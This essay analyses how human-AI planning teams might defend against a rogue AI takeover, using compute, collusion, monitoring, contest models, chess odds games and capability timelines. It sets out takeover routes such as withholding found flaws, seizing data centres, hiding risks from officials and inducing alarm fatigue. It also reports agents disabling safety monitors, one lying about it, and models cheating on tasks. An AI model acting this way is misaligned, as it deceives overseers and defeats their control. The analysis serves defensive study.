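The largest difference between attackers and defenders may be how quickly each can act on a flaw that an AI finds. An attacker can try to use it at once, but a software company has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and send it to customers, who then have to install it. A hospital may have to test the new version with its medical equipment, and a power company may have to wait until it can safely switch a machine off. Some machines also stay exposed because nobody remembers to update them.

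AI can shorten the time it takes to write and test software repairs, but much of the delay is organisational. Barak points out that finding flaws faster would be of little use without a system for sending out digitally signed repairs. He also cites MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

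Attackers are now much faster than that. The Deep View reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attackers go after 88% of known flaws within two days. The figure probably covers only flaws that attackers use at all, since they ignore many known flaws. If a hospital installs repairs once a month, a flaw announced at a random time will stay unrepaired for 15 days on average, leaving attackers about 13 days to use it.

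Finding flaws faster can even lengthen the delay in repairing them. Suppose a water utility can test and install 20 repairs a month. If its suppliers find 10 flaws a month, it keeps up. If AI helps them find 100, the utility falls behind by 80 a month, and attackers may learn where to look from each published repair. The utility could repair the systems that control its pumps first, or disconnect them from the internet.

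Developers of strong models can help defenders by giving them early access. Suppose a new model can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a program, and the software's maker uses it to repair all 90 before anyone else has the model. An attacker who later uses the same model will find the same 90 flaws, but can't exploit any of them against customers who have installed every repair. Against a customer who has installed only half of the repairs, the attacker can still exploit 45. Early access therefore helps most when the head start is long enough for customers to install the repairs, not just for the maker to write them.

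Those customers may have little money or expertise. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that any theory in which investment favours defence assumes that companies invest. If a company spends nothing, attackers who spend anything have the advantage. This is the most serious problem with applying Barak's ratio to a takeover, because defenders could have ten times the attackers' computing power in total while thousands of utilities have almost none.

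Early access also protects people less if the model is misaligned. A model that searched the world's most important software for flaws could report 89 and withhold one for later use. A second, unrelated model could check the first, in line with Drexler's proposal, but it would catch the omission only if it could find that flaw and reported it.

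## Which routes to takeover would better planning leave open?

A rogue AI could win without having better plans than its opponents. It might outnumber them, or share the faults of the AI that advises them. People might also give it power willingly, or have a good plan for stopping it and fail to carry it out. Human-AI planning teams would obstruct some of these routes much more than others.

### Weight of numbers

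In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would outnumber US armed forces personnel by more than 100 to 1 and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

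Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, but Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. Those figures count the whole world's chips instead of one company's. Agents can work around the clock, so even 33 million could put in as many hours as about 140 million people with 40-hour jobs.

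AIs may also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies could do as much thinking in a day as 50 million people, but they would still have to wait for deliveries, building work and human replies.

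Karnofsky's weakest assumption, for now, is that each copy could do anything a person can do remotely. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but they are still weak at open-ended work, so a hundred million of them are not yet equivalent to a hundred million skilled people.

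Which side the agents are on also matters. If a rogue AI controls one million of the world's 100 million agents, the defenders have 99 times as many. Karnofsky answers that this advantage would not help if the AIs people relied on joined the attack.

Most AI agents are more likely to be rogue at the same time if everyone uses the same model. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being rogue, and all its copies share its goals. If the whole world uses one model, there is a 10% chance that every agent is rogue. If ten unrelated models have equal shares, the chance that more than half of all agents are rogue is about 1 in 7,000. Real models are related, because companies use similar training methods and much of the same text, so the true figure would lie between these two.

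A large population of rogue copies would also need computers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky thinks the copies could get them by recruiting or threatening people to rent servers for them, or by faking records so that a company's machines appeared to be doing their assigned work. A planning team could make both harder by listing the large data centres, working out who is really paying for them and rehearsing how to shut them down. Narrow AI is well suited to these jobs, although some checks would reveal little. For example, an electricity meter that the rogue copies could not reach would show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was doing.

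The danger would remain even if people ran few AIs. Karnofsky points out that an escaped AI would then have little competition for server space and could copy itself widely. Planning teams could help most before the copies spread. Once rogue copies outnumbered the defenders' trustworthy AI and had safe places to run, a better plan might not make up for those advantages.

### Can defenders trust their advisers?

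Defenders have a numerical advantage only if their own AI does not work against them. Drexler argues that people can prevent AI systems from colluding. Collusion is easiest when only a few systems need to take part, when it can succeed even if some refuse, and when the systems have similar histories and goals. Repeated dealings between the systems also make collusion easier, as does being able to see what the others do.

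Designers can reverse these conditions. A water utility could ask one company's model for a plan to protect its pumps, then ask several other models, in separate sessions, what is wrong with it. Each would receive only the information it needed and would keep no memory of earlier sessions. A single honest critic that was capable enough to see the fault could then expose a misleading plan. Drexler assumes that people can control what each system knows. Such control is harder with today's agents, which may browse the web, keep notes and share files.

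Even a lone adviser could manipulate the people it advises. Drexler proposes that developers reward an adviser for how well things would go if people followed its advice, rather than for what happens after it gives the advice.

Suppose an AI adviser must recommend a plan to protect the power supply of 100 hospitals. Plan A would keep 80 of them running, but its risks are obvious, so officials have only a 50% chance of accepting it. Plan B would keep 60 running and looks safer, so they have a 90% chance of accepting it. If they reject the adviser's plan, 20 hospitals will keep their power. An adviser rewarded for how many hospitals keep their power can expect 50 from plan A and 56 from plan B, so it recommends plan B, even though plan A would protect more hospitals if accepted. It would do even better by recommending plan A and hiding the risks. If that raised the chance of acceptance to 90%,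 it could expect 74.

An adviser could be rewarded for how well its plan would work if officials followed it. That adviser would compare 80 with 60 and recommend plan A. It would gain nothing by hiding the risks, because its reward wouldn't depend on how likely officials were to accept the plan.

This is a sensible aim for training, but hard to achieve. Nobody sees the result of a plan that officials reject, so developers would have to rely on simulations or learn only from accepted plans. The model might also learn something other than what its developers meant to reward. Drexler adds that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive.

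Recent evidence shows that AI can weaken people's defences without collusion. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI dated to early October. In each, an agent doing routine software work considered whether to preserve a safety monitor, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

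Neither agent appears to have pursued a larger plan, so the incidents are not evidence of an attempted takeover. But Drexler's precautions against collusion would not have prevented them, because each agent acted alone. A simpler precaution would be a separate program, outside the agent's reach, that checks whether the monitor is still running.

Some models are much more likely than others to misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Several open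 models were also among the worst, so a small utility that chooses an open model because it is cheap could end up with one that cheats often.

Even the lowest of these rates would be a problem for a team that used AI constantly. If each run independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, 100 runs would have a 55% chance of including at least one case. People could catch many of these cases by checking the results, especially in software. They would find it much harder to tell whether an adviser had compared ten strategies or only written as if it had.

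### Shared errors

A cheating rate does not show whether two models go wrong in the same cases. Against a rogue AI, that overlap can matter more than how often each model goes wrong, because the rogue AI would choose the cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attack a network. A rogue AI cannot see how anyone would detect 100 of them, so it will use one of those. The defenders can choose between two advisers. One is closely related to the rogue AI and misses only 20 of the 1,000 attacks, but all 20 are among the 100 because the two systems tend to overlook the same things. The other is unrelated and misses 100 attacks, spread evenly across the 1,000.

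| Defenders' adviser | Misses among all 1,000 attacks | Misses among the 100 the rogue AI would use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related to the rogue AI | 20 (2%) | 20 (20%) |
| Unrelated to it | 100 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Both | 2 (0.2%) | 2 (2%) |

The related adviser is five times as reliable in an ordinary test but only half as reliable in the attack. The position is worse if the rogue AI is a copy of that adviser, because the rogue AI can try attacks on itself in advance, as the researchers did with their copy of KataGo, and pick one of the 20 that the adviser always misses.

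Defenders may therefore be safer pairing the best adviser with a different, weaker one than using two copies of the best. But buyers usually choose the software at the top of a ranking, and if every utility picks the same model this way, they will all have the same blind spots.

Buying from different companies may not be enough either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. This shows that models can share a fault, though not that they would miss the same attacks. One likely cause of the cheating is reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating that goes unnoticed.

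As in the diagnosis study, people can help because some of their errors differ from those of language models. An engineer who knows that a pump has been making a strange noise has evidence that no language model has. Older software can help for the same reason. A program that only compares files with a trusted copy cannot suggest a strategy, but it is unlikely to miss the same things as a language model.

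### Power that people hand over

If people willingly give an AI control, no contest takes place. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, more people would die if humans stayed in charge. Supporters make the same argument about self-driving cars.

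Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, and his view that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke in favor of human control.

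According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Castro suggests that Altman and Amodei may disagree less than their language implies, since both say people should stay in control and both sell products that automate increasingly complex work.

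Amodei's distinction is useful, but a long series of tasks can add up to something like government. A city might first let an AI schedule repairs to its power grid, then let it decide which districts lose power in a shortage, and later let it set the grid's budget. At first, the city could cancel any of these arrangements. But if it has 100 people who can run the grid without AI, and 15% of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, only about 20 will be left after ten years. The city would still have the legal right to take back control, but it might not have enough people to do it.

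If people willingly give an AI control, this becomes a takeover only if they later want it back and the AI can stop them. A rogue AI might therefore do best by being useful for years, which would take very little strategic skill.

Some people in the industry think such a transfer is inevitable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this belief a "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. He says people share it because the transfer seems inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. These are one executive's impression and one conversation, so they don't show how common the belief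 is. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know people do not want a handover but have no better plan. The only better plan Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

People who have debated gradual loss of control disagree about whether small losses of influence would compound. Losing 2% of their remaining influence each year would leave people with about 36% of their current influence after 50 years, while a single 10% loss would leave them with 90%. Optimists expect people to notice AI systems gaining wealth and power, and to train competing systems that do not take a share. Pessimists expect people to accept slightly misaligned AI because its benefits are so large, and perhaps to grant it legal rights that make it hard to replace.

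The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They could then keep all their formal powers but not know how to use them.

Better planning tools could speed up this process. If an adviser's last 99 plans all worked, reading the hundredth seems like a waste of time, and an official who insists on reading it may have to explain the delay. The same tools could also help people who want to keep control. A planning team could set an expiry date for each power it delegates, work out how many trained staff a city needs to run its grid by hand, and schedule regular drills. Mills reports that some AI leaders already fear a growing public and political backlash, so people may well insist on such limits.

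### A good plan that nobody carries out

Defenders can also lose because they doubt a warning. Suppose a monitoring system detects 99% of real takeover attempts and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless incidents. If one incident in 1,000 is a real attempt, then 100,000 incidents will produce 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Only 9% of the warnings are real, so officials who have seen ten false alarms may ignore the next warning.

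Narrow AI could help by checking each warning against other evidence. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about half of the warnings would be real. A rogue AI could respond by causing harmless incidents until people stopped paying attention to the warnings.

The AI could also offer an innocent explanation for whatever it did. OpenAI had its agents' records and still could not say for certain why the agents had weakened its monitoring. Officials facing a more capable system would have to decide with less evidence, while many people and businesses depended on it and did not want to lose it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover attempt, but notes that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and can still break out quickly.

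Even officials who believe the warning may disagree about what to do. Suppose five organisations decide whether to shut down a suspect model. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a shutdown in time if the attack is real, and a 5% chance if the alarm is false. If they judge independently, the chance of a shutdown depends heavily on how many must agree.

| Who must agree | Chance of acting on a real attack | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
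| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 33% | Almost none |
| Any three | 94% | 0.1% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 23% |

Requiring three votes is much better than requiring all five, and the organisations could adopt that rule without any AI. A planning team could help them choose the number by simulating hundreds of attacks and false alarms. But if all five organisations ask the same AI whether an attack is real, they may all make the same mistake, and the vote will add little protection.

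Defenders find it easier to act together when each can check the problem for itself. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort in October to disclose serious flaws that AI had found in core internet infrastructure. A software company can test whether such a flaw is real before paying to repair it, but it has no similar test for whether AI development is moving too fast. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported disagreement over calls for a coordinated slowdown, even as concern grew about AI escaping human control. Planning tools could forecast what each company would lose by slowing down and suggest ways to share those losses, but they could not make a company accept the deal if it expected to gain more by racing ahead.

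The defenders may also lack the authority to act. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) recounts an Axios report that executives at leading AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They reportedly thought no regulation could pass beforehand, but wanted to influence the rules politicians would adopt afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it treated none of them as inevitable.

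If those executives are right about the politics, the companies could have detailed plans for responding to an attack while governments still lacked the legal power to carry out their part. An AI could draft the necessary law in minutes and show legislators what harm a delay might do, but the legislators would still have to pass it. A grid operator with no legal right to disconnect a suspect data centre would have to ask for permission during the attack.

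## How much more capable would a rogue AI have to be?

Some routes to takeover don't involve a contest of skill. When a rogue AI does have to beat its opponents, the lead in skill it needs depends on how many more resources they have and how much luck is involved. Nobody has measured that lead, but we can calculate it under stated assumptions, and chess provides a measurement of how far skill can make up for missing resources.

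### From a lead to a chance of winning

The Elo formula turns a lead in skill into an expected score:

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Here *D* is the stronger player's rating lead and *E* is the share of the game points that player can expect. A 200-point rating lead gives *E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. With a 400-point lead, that player should score about 91.

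Ratings assume that both players start with equal forces. A rogue AI would probably start with some computers and no army, so we need a formula that also counts resources.

### A contest between unequal sides

Economists use a simple formula for contests such as lawsuits and election campaigns. The attacker's chance of winning is

*P* = (*ka*)^*m* / ((*ka*)^*m* + *d*^*m*)

The attacker has resources *a* and the defenders have resources *d*. The attacker's skill advantage is *k*, so if *k* is 3, it gets three times as much out of each unit of resources as the defenders do. The last term, *m*, is how much being stronger overall improves the chance of winning. An attacker that is twice as strong overall wins 67% of the time if *m* is 1, but 94% of the time if *m* is 4.

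Solving for *k* gives the skill advantage the attacker needs for a chosen chance of success:

*k* = (*d*/*a*) × (*P*/(1 − *P*))^(1/*m*)

Suppose the defenders have 100 units of resources and the rogue AI has one.

| Rogue AI's chance of winning | *k* needed if *m* = 1 | *k* needed if *m* = 2 | *k* needed if *m* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 10% | 11 | 33 | 58 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
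| 90% | 900 | 300 | 173 |

If luck plays a large part, a rogue AI with no skill advantage at all still has about a 1% chance.

Suppose planning tools make each unit of the defenders' resources three times as effective, which is equivalent to tripling *d*. Every number in the table then triples, whatever *m* is. The rogue AI needs a *k* of 300 instead of 100 for even odds. If its *k* stays at 100, its chance falls from 50% to 25% when *m* is 1, to 10% when *m* is 2 and to about 1% when *m* is 4.

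The threefold gain is an invented figure, and the model makes several other assumptions that favour the defenders:

- The tools help only the defenders. If they also doubled what the rogue AI got from its own unit, the *k* it needed would rise by half instead of tripling.
- All the defenders act together. If only a tenth of them respond in time, the rogue AI needs a tenth of the skill advantage.
- There is a single contest. A rogue AI that could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.
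- Neither side can take the other's resources. If the rogue AI seized just two of the defenders' 100 units, it would have three units against 98. Even with the threefold gain from planning tools, it would need a *k* of only 98, slightly less than before the defenders had the tools.

The last of these matters most. Barak's ratio of defenders' to attackers' computing power corresponds to *d*/*a* here. When *a* is small, a small theft of computing power changes the ratio far more than a large improvement in defence does. If defenders have a big lead in resources, keeping a rogue AI out of the data centres may help them more than planning better.

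### Chess with missing pieces

A stronger chess player can give odds, which means starting without a piece to even out the game. Leela's developers run versions of the engine, which learned by playing against itself, that give odds to people online. In 2024, Leela played grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without a knight and won 14 of 18 games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that grandmaster Awonder Liang won only one of 14 games with the same advantage.

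Leela later played with larger handicaps. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes slow games that Leela started without a rook and compares them with fast ones. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a contest in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each side | Score, Leela first |
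| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Liang | Various, including 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | 17 club players and masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

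Masters and grandmasters competed for a $300 prize by playing more than 400 games at that speed against Leela, which was running on a home computer. Only Xiong finished ahead. The runner-up lost 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

The Elo formula puts these results on a common scale. In Jerusalem, Leela played without a rook and scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166. That score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Based on such results and experience from other games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight, and about 2400 when it starts without a rook. Without two knights, the figure is probably closer to 2000.

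These estimates convert a loss of resources into an equivalent loss of skill. Starting without a rook instead of a knight lowers Leela's rating by about 200 points, and starting without both knights instead of one lowers it by about 600. These figures are rough, especially for two knights, where the Jerusalem evidence was five games, three of them against juniors whose ratings were probably too low.

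Having more time to think helped the humans about as much as the second knight did. Without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. It moved quickly in both, so most of the difference probably comes from its opponents having more time in Jerusalem. Some may come from the opponents' strength, since Leela also did better against the stronger players in Jerusalem. Its performance rating against titled players there was 2417, which narrows the gap to about 500 points. This gives defenders a reason to value anything that slows an attack.

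Odds chess also suggests how a narrow tool could help a side with more resources but less skill. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by a conventional engine. The humans had no computer help, and they mostly lost to complicated tactics that players of their strength can usually find with enough time. With an engine to check each move, even one somewhat weaker than Leela, they would almost certainly have kept their extra rook and won.

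The comparison with chess understates a rogue AI's difficulty in one way and overstates it in another. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a rook 5, each side normally starts with 39 points of material, so playing against Leela without one of its rooks gives the human only about 15% more. People would start with far more than 15% more resources than a rogue AI, and no chess result shows that skill could overcome such a difference. However, a rogue AI could take over its opponents' computers, while Leela cannot use its opponent's pieces.

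Leela has also had practice that a rogue AI would lack. Its developers trained a special network for playing from behind, and by December 2025 the odds versions had played over a million games. Ordinary Leela was already far stronger than any human, but the knight-odds version still improved enormously when it switched to that network. An AI that is excellent at planning when the sides are evenly matched may therefore be much worse at winning from a weak position, at least until it has practised.

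### How long would a higher bar last?

Suppose the bar does rise threefold. To find out how long that would protect anyone, we need to know how fast AI is improving, and time horizons are the most convenient measure. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a threefold rise in the bar meant that a rogue AI needed a threefold longer time horizon, AI would make up the difference in

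3.6 × log₂(3) ≈ 5.7 months

This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that an AI with three times the horizon gets three times as much out of its resources, which is what a threefold *k* means. If Lewis is right that no measure of AI can support such ratios, there is no correct way to convert horizon into *k*, though some guesses are more reasonable than others.

Measurement error is a smaller problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would leave the delay at about 5 to 6.5 months. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

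These tasks may not resemble anything in a takeover. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are mostly software work, self-contained and clearly specified, with results that a program can score. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has seen in its own work.

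If horizons in real work were 33 times shorter but grew at the same pace, they would reach any given length about 18 months later. That would postpone the danger, but tripling the horizon a rogue AI needs would still add only 5.7 months. Tripling it would add more time if real-world horizons also grew more slowly, as Naam says they did at OpenAI between June and October. With a doubling time of seven months, for example, it would add about 11 months.

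Progress could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a threefold rise in the bar would add less than three months' delay.

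### The defenders' lag

The calculation so far has assumed which tools the defenders have, but in practice many would be using AI weaker than the best available. By the same arithmetic, if horizons double every 3.6 months, AI that is *L* months behind the leader has a horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times shorter.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of the lag. A utility might choose one because it is cheap or keeps data private. In an emergency, the utility might also have no alternative if the rogue AI was a leading company's closed model and nobody trusted that company's other models.

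*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open model lags by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where defenders may need AI most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months, based on an index of cyber ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the same figure in October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. That model may have narrowed the gap slightly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks,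 about five months after the closed model appeared.

| Defenders' AI | Lag behind the best public model | Leader's horizon compared with theirs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 1.8 times as long |
| Amazon Ergo | 6 months | 3.1 times as long |
| Best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 times as long |
| A leading model from a year ago | 12 months | 10 times as long |

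The last column is another illustration, because the lags come from other indexes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) made the same kind of conversion with a slower doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, and found that a 4.4-month lag meant a 1.74-fold difference in task length. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a 2.3-fold difference.

The lag can cancel the benefit of better planning. Suppose a rogue AI needs a time horizon three times that of the defenders' AI. A rogue version of today's best public model would already have that lead if the defenders used the best open model for cybersecurity, but not if they used Kimi for general planning.

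A rogue AI might have a larger lead over defenders if it were a laboratory's unreleased model. Leading laboratories have stronger models than they have released, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier. If a company's unreleased model were three months ahead of the public ones, defenders using Kimi would be six months behind it, and the unreleased model's horizon would be about 3.2 times as long as Kimi's.

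Slow adoption adds to the lag. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day every day after that. If AI progress speeds up and a hospital keeps replacing its models at the same pace, it falls further behind. A three-month lag means a 1.8-fold difference at today's pace, but a 3.2-fold difference if the doubling time is 1.8 months. Buying new models sooner could therefore help a slow organisation as much as a large improvement in the models themselves.

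### Does the human contribution grow with the tools?

How much people help a planning team depends on whether they add a fixed amount to their AI's capability or multiply it. Suppose the defenders' AI has one unit of capability today and the people working with it add two more. A rogue AI would then need three times the capability it would need against the AI alone. Suppose also that the defenders' AI doubles in capability every 3.6 months, in line with time horizons.

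If the people always add two units, their share shrinks quickly. If they always triple what the AI could do alone, it never shrinks.

| Time from now | Worth of the AI alone | Rise in the bar if people add two units | Delay this buys | Delay if people triple the AI's worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 1 | 3-fold | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.6-fold | 2.5 months | 5.7 months |
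| 1 year | 10 | 1.2-fold | 4 weeks | 5.7 months |
| 2 years | 102 | 1.02-fold | 3 days | 5.7 months |

Even in the more optimistic column, people gain the same few months at any date. Tripling the usefulness of their AI does not put them steadily further ahead of a rogue AI that is improving at the same rate.

The chess record looks more like a fixed human contribution, or worse, since the human share shrank until it no longer showed in the results. Human review of an AI's plans has the same weakness once the AI writes more than people can read, unless better tools also make each review more useful.

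Physical access is different because better AI makes the person who has it more valuable. Suppose a rogue AI has sabotaged one of 1,000 substations, and an engineer has time to inspect ten. Choosing at random, the engineer has a 1% chance of finding the damage. An AI that narrows the search to 20 substations raises the chance to 50%, and one that narrows it to ten makes it certain. Neither AI could confirm the sabotage without the engineer if the rogue AI had falsified every sensor reading. The gain from better AI stops once the AI can identify the right ten substations, and it disappears if the rogue AI can use false evidence to send the engineer to the wrong ones.
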